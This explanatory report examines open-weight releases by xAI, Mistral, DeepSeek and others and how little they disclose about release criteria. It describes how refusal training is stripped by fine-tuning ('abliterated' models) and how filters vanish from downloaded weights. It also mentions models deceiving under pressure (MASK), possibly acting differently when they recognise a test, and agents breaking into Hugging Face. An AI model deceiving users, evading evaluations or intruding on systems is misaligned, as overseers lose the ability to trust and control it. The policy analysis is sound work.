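# Open-weight releases by xAI, Mistral and Chinese labs, and how little they disclosed about release criteria

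## What changes when a developer publishes model weights, and what is a release criterion?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has put its weights online for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone with the weights and large enough computers can run the model. In September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The best known of these come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI have also published weights.

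Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on servers they control. They have also published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that list the severe risks they test for and describe what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Until the last weeks of 2026, most companies that publish weights had not said in advance which risks would stop a release.

People often call these models "open source". Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the phrase as imprecise shorthand, because the developers seldom release their training data or code. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation have more careful definitions, which grade openness by which components a developer releases and under what licence. The weights matter most for misuse, because a person can run and retrain a model without seeing its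 training data.

The usual alternative to publishing weights is hosted deployment, in which users reach the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs) and the weights stay on the developer's machines. Many companies do both with the same model. A developer that only hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as a defining feature of the subject.

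### What publication removes

A hosted model has several safeguards that are not part of the model itself. Anthropic, for example, runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut the accounts responsible, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. A downloaded copy has no such screening. Developers can publish their filters alongside the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this is worth doing, but whoever runs the model can easily switch them off.

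The developer also loses the ability to ban accounts, because people who download the weights don't need one, and it loses most of its knowledge of what people do with the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found users working with its closed Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because every request passed through a system it oversees.

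Publishing weights also limits a developer's ability to fix a model later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each holder of the old one would decide whether to install it.

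For the same reason, a developer cannot effectively recall weights it has published. It can delete its own files, but Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that this would have no practical effect while other copies remain online. A closed developer whose weights were stolen would be in much the same position.

Users also find prompts that get round the safeguards of closed, hosted models, and some closed companies sell fine-tuning services (further training on a customer's own data) that can override those safeguards. Running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues place the risk at the frontier mainly with well-resourced actors. They add, however, that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models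 on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model that no longer refuses requests. The count doesn't measure how many of these models are capable or how many people use them to do harm.

### Why further training can undo refusals

Once the filters are gone, the main protection left is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers create it late in training by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals. By then the model has already learned most of what it knows from a vast body of text. Refusal training mostly changes when the model will display that knowledge and does little to the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the result as a "wrapper" learned on top of capabilities that remain in the model.

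This is why a little more training can reverse it. Someone who retrains the model only has to change how it responds to requests, not teach it chemistry. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist retraining, with limited success so far. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, cites work in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse such techniques. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make doing so laborious.

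Another approach is to keep hazardous material out of the original training data, so that there is less to restore later. O'Brien and colleagues built safeguards this way, and Tse and colleagues rate the approach among the most durable defences. But a model can still use a dangerous fact it never learned if a user supplies it. Filtering markedly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies, while one attempt with gpt-oss had no useful effect. It is unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use much the same skills.

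A safety test that counts refusals measures the model's safeguards. To learn what someone could do by misusing the weights, testers have to retrain the model for harmful tasks and then measure what it can do. This is called an adversarial fine-tuning test. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

### Six questions for a release criterion

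A release criterion is a condition, stated before the decision, that a model must meet before its developer publishes the weights. The timing matters, since a condition that appears after the release may be no more than a justification for it. The recommendation in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, is to tie release decisions to "concrete, testable safety criteria". Six questions bring out how far a developer has done so:

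1. Which risks does the developer name?
2. At what level of capability does a risk begin to restrict release?
3. Did the developer test the model without service filters, and again after adversarial fine-tuning?
4. Against what baseline does it judge the risk?
5. Who decides?
6. What happens if the model fails?

Two documents from the end of 2026 give examples of possible answers. In November, staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, jointly wrote a framework (Tse and colleagues) as advice for developers in general. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December binds only DeepSeek.

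DeepSeek names cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. Much of the value of putting these choices in writing is that readers can dispute them.

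Naming a risk does not limit releases until someone also sets a capability threshold. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers. L1 models fall below the strongest existing open-weight models, L2 models match or beat those but trail the best closed models, and L3 models perform at the level of the best closed models. The company compares models separately for each risk area, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), so a model with middling overall scores can still be placed in a high tier for hacking. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted service. Publishing the weights gives every kind of user access to the model, including well-funded ones, and the developer cannot exclude any of them.

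The third question has two parts, and a developer may satisfy only one of them. Exame reports that DeepSeek plans to switch off its service-layer protections when testing models it may release for download. This tests the model as a downloader first receives it, with its refusals intact. Testing after adversarial fine-tuning shows what the downloader could turn the model into with further work, and Tse and colleagues call this necessary before any open-weight release.

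Many developers and researchers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. The choice of baseline can determine the result. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open models already available from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release looks like a small addition when compared with those open models, but compared with the closed model it looks like the release of near-frontier capability that no one can control any longer.

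A relative baseline also moves. DeepSeek's L1 tier covers anything weaker than the best open model of the day, so when a competitor publishes something better, the tier expands to include stronger models. A model that needed special approval one month might not need it the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases even when each looks acceptable by itself, and they advise developers to review the cumulative trend. Their framework also sets fixed "red lines" for outcomes that are unacceptable whatever else is on the market.

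DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee that must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model before release. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and staff, with outside experts invited when necessary.

The last question distinguishes a release criterion from a testing plan. DeepSeek says it will not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Inc. Russia reports that, short of withholding a model, DeepSeek can delay the weights, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, and may still offer the model through its own website and API. Tse and colleagues propose three similar zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Both documents therefore treat the choice of release channel as a separate decision.

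DeepSeek's answers are fuller than most, but one of its criteria is vague. For an L3 model, the company must find a "sufficient safety margin" between the remaining risk and its red lines, then record its reasoning in internal documents. The committee decides how wide a margin is sufficient, and outsiders have little means of checking its decision because the records are internal.

### Reasons, licences and criteria

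Developers' reasons for openness are easy to mistake for release criteria. DeepSeek, in an explanatory document about its models, says it follows an open-source approach to promote "technological inclusivity". There are good reasons for openness. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, and defenders can adapt it to their needs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to study the attack after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. But such reasons apply to dangerous models as much as to harmless ones, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop releasing weights.

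A licence condition governs what people may lawfully do with weights that are already public. In the summer of 2026 MiniMax, a Shanghai company, released a video-generation model, MiniMax-H3, under an unusually strict licence. AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West* describes its terms. The licence bars use in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, requires authorisation for organisations whose products earn more than $20 million a year, and forbids using the model to improve other AI models. MiniMax cited uncertain regulation abroad, and Hollywood studios were suing it over copyright. Such terms may well restrain a law-abiding company, but a criminal with a copy can ignore them. The terms also do not set a level of danger at which MiniMax would have withheld the weights.

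A developer can also keep a model closed without having a release criterion. Alibaba withheld the weights of its top model in the spring of 2026, a decision Transpacifica attributes to business strategy. A company that withholds weights for commercial reasons may later publish them for the same kind of reasons, regardless of what the model can do by then.

### The developers

| Developer | Country | Main open family | Recent open release | Published framework, as of December 2026 |
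|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | Grok | Grok-2 (August 2025) | August 2025 (draft in February 2025) |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | None established |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Qwen3.8 (2026) | None established |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (2026) | 3 December 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Kimi K3 (2026) | None established |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | November 2026, with Concordia AI |
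| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | MiniMax-H3 (August 2026) | None established |

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, also publishes weights, under the name Hunyuan. Two of the companies have changed their names. Zhipu now trades as Z.ai. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it published the Grok weights as xAI.

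## What did xAI say about publishing older Grok models?

xAI has published the weights of two Grok models and promised a third. Most of what it has said about these decisions comes from short posts by Elon Musk on X, his social network. The company also has a written safety framework, with versions dated February, August and December 2025 and June 2026. None of them contains a condition that a model must meet before xAI puts its weights online.

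### Two releases and a promise

xAI published its first open model, Grok-1, in March 2024. It has 314 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and its licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use. TechEBlog's *xAI Grok 2.5 Open-Source Model Hugging Face* describes Grok-1 as a raw base model. This means that xAI released it as it stood after the first long stage of training on text, before teaching it to hold a conversation or turn down requests. Someone who wanted to misuse Grok-1 had no refusals to remove, although a base model is also harder to use, because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question.

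xAI's next release, in August 2025, was a model that Musk calls Grok 2.5 and its licence calls Grok 2. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* gives its size as 268 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides parts of the network into groups (here, eight) and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Musk wrote in the announcement, quoted by People Matters, that Grok 2.5 "was our best model last year" and that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months". He gave no reason for publishing the weights and mentioned no safety tests.

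xAI attached much tighter terms to this model than to Grok-1. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model with its weights*, research and non-commercial use is free, while businesses must follow xAI's guidelines. Anyone who passes the model on has to credit xAI and include the words "Powered by xAI". Users may not train other large AI models with it. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer whom Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes, said the licence had "some anti-competitive terms". The ban on training other models mainly protects xAI from competitors. Like MiniMax's licence, it has no bearing on how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to keep it private.

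In August 2025, Musk had suggested a date six months away, February 2026. That month, someone asked him on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). There is no sign that xAI had published the weights or explained the delay by December 2026, ten months later. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The new ownership may have changed the plan, but that is a guess.

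xAI has also published code, so headlines about it "open-sourcing" something don't always refer to model weights. In January 2026 it published X's recommendation algorithm. In July it published the code for Grok Build, a programming assistant that runs on the Grok 4.5 model, after researchers found that earlier versions had copied users' entire code repositories to the cloud. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) lists the assistant's core loop, tools, interface and extension system as what xAI released, but not the weights of Grok 4.5.

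In November 2026, during a dispute over Chinese models in Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX owns, Musk wrote that his companies do not offer open-source models. Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026) treats this as a play on words based on the difference between open source and open weights. Musk may have been right in the strict sense, but he had called Grok 2.5 "open source" fifteen months earlier, so the remark is weak evidence about what he intends to do with Grok 3.

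### What the frameworks cover

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, a set of safety pledges that AI companies made in May 2024, and it published a draft framework the following February. In the draft, xAI said it expected to apply the policy to future models "not currently in development". That excluded Grok 2, which was already in use, and Grok 3, which xAI launched the same month.

The draft includes a table of tests in which each limit is a placeholder, "X%", with an example beside it. The example limit is 15% for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. The example limit is 30% for Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges on which the leading model of 2024 scored 35%.

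xAI wrote in the draft that safeguards are adequate "only if" Grok's performance stays within these limits, which suggests that it meant to test the model with its safeguards working. A model that refuses to answer virology questions gets a low score however much virology it knows. If xAI had adopted the limits and applied them to a model with its refusals removed, it would have had something close to a release criterion for weights, and a strict one, since the best models of the time would have failed.

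xAI (2025) published the finished version, its *Risk Management Framework*, on 20 August 2025. It kept most of the draft's tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking but dropped their example limits. It set two firm limits, a new one on answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries and one on dishonesty that the draft had given as an example. It also dropped the draft's exclusion of existing models. The framework covers the "development, deployment, and release" of models such as Grok, but xAI did not discuss publishing weights in it, although it released Grok 2.5 that same month.

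The August text describes tiered access to deployed models. xAI may reserve a model's full abilities for trusted parties, partners and government agencies, and give mobile app users fewer features than large businesses. If it learns that someone is using its systems to cause serious harm, it may revoke that person's account or temporarily shut the system down. All of these measures depend on xAI hosting the model, so none would work on downloaded weights.

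xAI also left itself room to set a bad test result aside. It wrote that for "a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits of deploying a model might outweigh the risks that a test had identified. The example it gave changed between the two versions. In February, xAI suggested that a model with a high risk of misuse for hacking "may be beneficial to release overall" if it helped defenders more than attackers. In August, xAI wrote that such a model might be beneficial to release "to certain trusted parties". This is a real narrowing. Someone could have used the February wording to argue for publishing the weights of a strong hacking model, while the August example fits only controlled access. The general clause remained, though, and xAI did not say who would do the weighing or what evidence they would need.

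In December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and adapted it to a new Californian transparency law. Both limits stayed the same. xAI added that its reviews before deployment cover test results and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The new version mentions model weights only as something to protect from theft. xAI encrypts them, restricts which employees can access them and monitors for unauthorised transfers. The framework does not explain how protected weights come to be published, although a company can reasonably guard its current model while publishing an old one.

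The June 2026 version is a more thorough rewrite. xAI (2026) organised it around four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI took much of the vocabulary from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models. The company now promises to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it calls its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". Publishing weights would presumably count as releasing a model for public use, so this commitment would apply to open-weight releases.

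xAI's 2026 text drops the numerical limits of 2025, which makes it much harder to tell what counts as acceptable. xAI refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins without saying where any tier begins or how wide a margin must be. Outsiders could compare the 2025 limits with a published result, but under the 2026 text they can check only whether xAI claims to have made a judgement.

The June text also comes closer than any other version to a provision on open weights. xAI says it chooses safety measures "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This could mean that a downloadable model needs different protection from a hosted one, but xAI does not say what that protection would be. It lists refusal training, instructions to the model and filters, and only refusal training is part of the weights. Elsewhere xAI mentions "downstream modifiers", meaning people who alter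 a model after its release, but only as one of several groups who might report an incident.

### Why a pass by the hosted Grok says little about its weights

The August 2025 limits are the only firm numbers xAI has published as conditions for deployment.

One of them concerns biology and chemistry. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to assemble a set of harmless and restricted queries. It made "system deployment" conditional on Grok answering fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. To keep the rate down, xAI identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as evading controls on restricted supplies. It then set up AI filters that scan users' conversations for these topics and respond with a brief refusal.

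xAI does not state whether these filters are on when it measures the answer rate. The natural reading is that they are, since the condition applies to the deployed system and the filters are part of it. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Imagine that testers send Grok 100 restricted queries. The model itself refuses 70 of them, and filters on xAI's servers stop another 27. The hosted system answers the remaining three, or 3%, and passes. Now imagine that xAI publishes the weights. The filters stay behind, so the downloaded model answers 30 of the same 100 queries, which is six times the limit.

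The gap could easily be wider. xAI also enforces its refusal policy through a system prompt, a set of instructions that Grok receives before the user's message. Anyone who runs a downloaded model writes their own system prompt. If 20 of the 70 refusals had depended on xAI's instructions, removing those instructions would raise the answer rate to 50%. Retraining the model to comply could bring the rate close to 100%.

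| Hypothetical set-up | Refused by the model | Stopped by filters | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| On xAI's servers | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Downloaded, with xAI's instructions kept | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Downloaded, with the instructions removed | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Downloaded and retrained to comply | 0 | 0 | 100 |

These figures are invented, and the real ones for any Grok model could be better or worse. They also don't account for the quality of the answers. A model that gives useless advice on every restricted query would fail xAI's test, while an expert model that refuses nearly all of them would pass. The test is a reasonable way to check a hosted service, but it does not measure what the model knows. xAI lists several tests that do, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but its August framework sets no score at which it would withhold a model.

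Some of xAI's safety arguments would still apply to a downloaded model. In August 2025, xAI relied on outside assessments that found its models less capable than a human professional at long, realistic cyberattacks. Publishing the weights does not make a model better at hacking, although later training or better tools might. On nuclear weapons, xAI argued that its models had not learned secret information and that governments tightly control the necessary materials. That argument applies wherever the model runs. In biology and chemistry, however, xAI's case depends heavily on the filters, and the company considered Grok 4, its flagship at the time, strong in both subjects.

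The other limit concerns honesty, which xAI uses as an indicator of whether people might lose control of a model. A benchmark called MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes here but no in a neutral setting, the answer counts as a lie. xAI required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 for deployment.

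This limit is very loose. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model could pass without being honest most of the time. It is also doubtful that MASK measures the right thing. A model that flatters the zoo is doing what its user seems to want, whereas a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own aim might behave well during the test. xAI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a system may change its behaviour if it can recognise a test. xAI also uses the system prompt to tell Grok not to deceive people, but anyone who downloads the weights can write a prompt that tells it the opposite.

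xAI soon launched a model that exceeded the limit. About a week after publishing the framework it released Grok Code Fast 1, a hosted programming model, and reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% in the accompanying model card. It argued there that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and that few people would use a programming model as a general assistant. Both points are plausible, but the limit as xAI wrote it has no exception for weaker or specialised models. The clause about benefits outweighing risks might have covered the case, but xAI did not invoke it or acknowledge that the model was over the limit.

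Grok 2 would also have failed, since it had lied in 63% of MASK tests and been honest in 14%. On the plainest reading, xAI set a condition for deploying its models and, in the same month, published the weights of one that did not meet it. However, the version published as Grok 2.5 may have scored somewhat differently, and xAI may never have meant the limit to apply to downloads. I do not think missing the limit made Grok 2.5 dangerous, because MASK scores are weak evidence of danger, but the release suggests that nobody at xAI was treating the framework as a test for publishing weights.

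### The habit of publishing only superseded models

xAI's only apparent rule for releasing weights is that a model must be out of date. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was running stably, which it expected to take a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. TechBriefly describes this as the company's general pattern. No version of the framework mentions this practice, so xAI could drop it without changing its written policy.

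Releasing only older models has some value for safety. It keeps xAI's strongest model on servers where the company can filter requests and close accounts. It also gives xAI time to see how people misuse a model before it loses control of it. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, the model had been in use since 2024. Other developers had overtaken it by then, and Beebom placed open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai ahead in the open-weight race. Anyone looking for a model to misuse had better options, so the release probably added little risk.

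That is a good defence of the Grok 2.5 release, but it depends on what other companies had already published. A superseded model is only certain to be weaker than its successor. If xAI led the field by a wide margin, its second-best model might be more capable than every open model, and the habit of publishing older models would still allow xAI to release it.

The gap between successive models also varies a great deal. Tweakers reports that xAI said it trained Grok 3 with ten times as much computing power as Grok 2, so publishing Grok 3 after Grok 2 would mean releasing a model that took ten times the computation. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but nothing in the habit of publishing older models would prompt anyone to check the next one's capabilities.

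In other cases the old and new models may be closely related. According to the training dates xAI appended to its December 2025 framework, Grok 2 began training in about February 2024, while Grok 3 and Grok 4 both began in about September 2024. xAI does not explain the shared date. One possibility is that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share the same first stage of training and differ mainly in what xAI did afterwards. If so, someone with Grok 3's weights would already have much of what went into Grok 4, and could try to add some of the rest. The names, which make Grok 3 sound a full generation older, may overstate the difference.

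The habit also doesn't guarantee any particular delay. A model becomes outdated when its developer launches another, and xAI has been launching them quickly. It released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. IBTimes UK reports that on 10 November Musk said Grok 4.8 had finished its first stage of training and Grok 5 might surpass a leading Anthropic model within "2 or 3 months". His forecasts are often optimistic, but if companies replace their models every few months, a superseded model can be very recent.

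The most serious problem is that every model eventually becomes old, so a rule based on age only postpones publication. This matters little while old models are harmless, but xAI's own descriptions of the hacking risk suggest that may change. In August 2025, it judged its models' hacking ability to be below that of a human professional. By June 2026, it wrote that frontier models with suitable tools could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding weaknesses, building exploits and carrying out campaigns. xAI was describing frontier models in general and gave no score for Grok, but if the description fits the Grok of mid-2026, that model will still have those abilities when xAI considers it obsolete. Defenders may have fixed many of the weaknesses it can find by then, which is a fair argument for waiting, but how long they need depends on the software, not on xAI's launch schedule.

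xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in July 2025 but still seems to be keeping Grok 3's weights private, which is more cautious than its habit of publishing older models would suggest. The reason might be concern about misuse, commercial interest or neglect, but xAI has not said. xAI could easily turn its habit into a release criterion. It already has a list of tests for dangerous knowledge, which it could run on Grok 3 without filters and again after retraining the model to comply with harmful requests. It could state in advance the score above which it would not release the weights.

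## What reasons and safeguards did Mistral disclose for its open models?

Mistral, a Paris company, has published model weights far more often than xAI, and it presents openness as one of its main attractions for customers. Most of the reasons it gives for openness concern who controls a model. It has published much less about what its models could do if misused. As of December 2026, it appeared to have published no condition that a model must meet before release.

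### From a bare download to Large 3

| Model | Launch | Weights | Licence for public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Private | None |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Public | Non-commercial research licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Private | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
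| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Public | Modified MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Public | "Coming soon" at preview |

Mistral posted its first model, Mistral 7B, as a bare download. It has 7.3 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer. Three months later, Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture of experts with 46.7 billion parameters. It released both under Apache 2.0, a licence it describes as permitting use "without any constraints".

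Mistral made its plainest statement about safety in *Model weights*, a page of its technical documentation that dates from October 2025 or earlier. The company wrote that its open models, both the base models and the versions trained to follow instructions, were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. It directed anyone who wanted a safer model to a tutorial on adding guardrails. On this account, Mistral had largely left out refusal training, the main safeguard that can be built into a model's weights.

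Mistral restricted commercial use of its models before it became stricter about safety. People could use or modify the weights of Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, only for research and other non-commercial purposes. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that businesses could use the model through Mistral's paid API. Mistral also invited them to buy a commercial licence. Companies that paid got the same model, so the restriction mainly protected Mistral's income.

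Microsoft offered Large 2 through Azure, its cloud service. Its catalogue entry, *Mistral Large (2407)*, has headings for safety evaluations and known limitations, but under each, Microsoft stated that the provider had not supplied the information. Mistral may have run tests that it did not report to Microsoft. On Azure, Microsoft screened prompts and answers with its own filters by default.

Mistral returned to Apache 2.0, one of its most permissive licences, for Large 3. It called the 675-billion-parameter model its most capable to date. Releasing its strongest model under such a permissive licence suggests that Mistral was not using licences to restrict more capable models. It explained the choice by saying that open models put "AI in people's hands".

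### Why some models stayed closed

Besides the private models in the table, Mistral has a proprietary reasoning model called Magistral Medium, according to *Mistral AI*, a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the company. Mistral does not appear to have cited danger as the reason for keeping any of these models closed, and several signs suggest the reason was revenue.

When Mistral launched Medium 3, it described the model as "resoundingly better" than leading open models such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and in the same passage hinted that it would open the larger model it was working on. This is one sign that Mistral did not withhold models for being too capable, since a company that did so would more likely have kept the larger model closed.

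Mistral was also willing to let paying customers hold private weights. The Decoder reported that companies could run Medium 3 on their own premises with as few as four graphics processors, and could train it further. Under Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms*, customers with access to weights must keep them "highly confidential", report any leak immediately, and guard them at least as strictly as their own confidential information of similar sensitivity. This is a normal way to protect a trade secret, but it makes the level of security depend on each customer's habits. A developer worried about criminals stealing a dangerous model would probably set a fixed standard.

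In February 2026, two months after publishing the weights of Large 3, Mistral released a speech-transcription model, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, and kept its weights private. The transcription model seems unlikely to be more dangerous than Large 3.

When a company withholds weights for commercial reasons, anonymous users can't download them, but only for as long as those reasons last. Mistral launched Medium 3 in May 2025 and, according to the dates on its site, Medium 3.5 less than a year later. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records that Mistral made the weights of Medium 3.5 public while also selling access through its API.

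### Large 4 and its refusal score

Mistral made Large 4 publicly available on 6 October 2026, at first only through its API. The weights were due on 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French site Le Recul was sceptical, noting in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that the announcement used "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

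Mistral released the weights two days late. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October that they were on Hugging Face. The published model differed from the preview because Mistral had spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral had therefore announced a release date before it finished training the model. It may have been ready to postpone the release if a safety test went badly, but it does not seem to have named a result that would have made it do so.

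Mistral featured hacking prominently in the release. Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source software. Some customers were already using the model to look for ways to break into their own applications.

Mistral also reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average, the highest rate the company had measured among open models. The requests came from the public benchmarks JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The preview had scored 95%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 94%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma-4-31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

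This is a real change from "not tuned for safety". Mistral attributed the refusals to guardrails built into the model, so a downloaded copy should have them too. However, Mistral's chart comparing refusals leaves out two models that scored higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index, a broader measure of the ability to find and fix flaws. Large 4 scored 51%, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 56% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The chart includes an older DeepSeek model instead of V4.1-Flash.

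The benchmarks also consist largely of openly harmful requests. An attacker could instead present a victim's software as their own and ask the model to find and demonstrate a flaw. Large 4 is supposed to help with this kind of work, and Mistral advertises that it does so "without unnecessary refusals". The refusal score does not measure how much help an attacker would get this way, or after retraining the model to comply.

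Outside companies also tested Large 4, but the results Mistral published are about its usefulness. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, found that it detected vulnerabilities about as reliably as other frontier models. That is a reason for customers to use the model, but it is also evidence of what an attacker would gain from the weights, which matters in deciding whether to publish them.

### Mistral's case for openness

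In the Large 4 announcement, Mistral wrote that open models give people and institutions the power to "own, customize, and control their AI". Mistral (2026) had described its aim in similar terms when it released Small 4 that March. The practical argument is good, because a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patient records on its own machines, retrain the model for its specialities and go on using it if Mistral raises its prices or withdraws the product. Mistral cannot recall weights once it has published them, which is a serious problem for safety but also a large part of what such a customer wants.

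Mistral extends this argument to countries. It trained Large 4 on European infrastructure and calls its offering "sovereign AI", meaning AI that does not depend on a foreign supplier. *European AI*, a set of policy proposals from Mistral, describes competing regions as becoming "less open or predictable". A government that relies on an American or Chinese service could lose access through a decision it has no part in.

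But Mistral could supply the weights to a European government under a confidentiality agreement, as its terms for commercial products allow, and the government could still run and alter the model. The argument from independence therefore supports giving customers the weights more clearly than it supports putting them online. Public release has the added benefits that small companies and researchers don't have to negotiate with Mistral, and nobody depends on its willingness to renew a contract.

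Outside scrutiny is a better reason for fully public weights, particularly in Mistral's case. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models graded the company's disclosures about Medium 3 in December 2025. Its *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes terms of service that forbid users of Mistral's products to bypass moderation or test for vulnerabilities. But a researcher can download Large 3 and test it without asking permission. This scrutiny comes only after publication, however. Large 4's three weeks as a hosted preview would have been a good time to invite independent safety tests.

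Mistral also argues that whoever deploys a model should decide how to moderate it. A reading tutor for children and a tool for analysing malware need very different rules, so a developer that imposed one set on both would serve at least one of them badly. To help deployers, Mistral offers a separate moderation model that flags nine categories of content, and an optional setting that adds safety instructions to a user's prompt. ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety* interprets the Medium 3.5 model card as giving deployers the main responsibility for safety, though it acknowledges that this is partly an inference.

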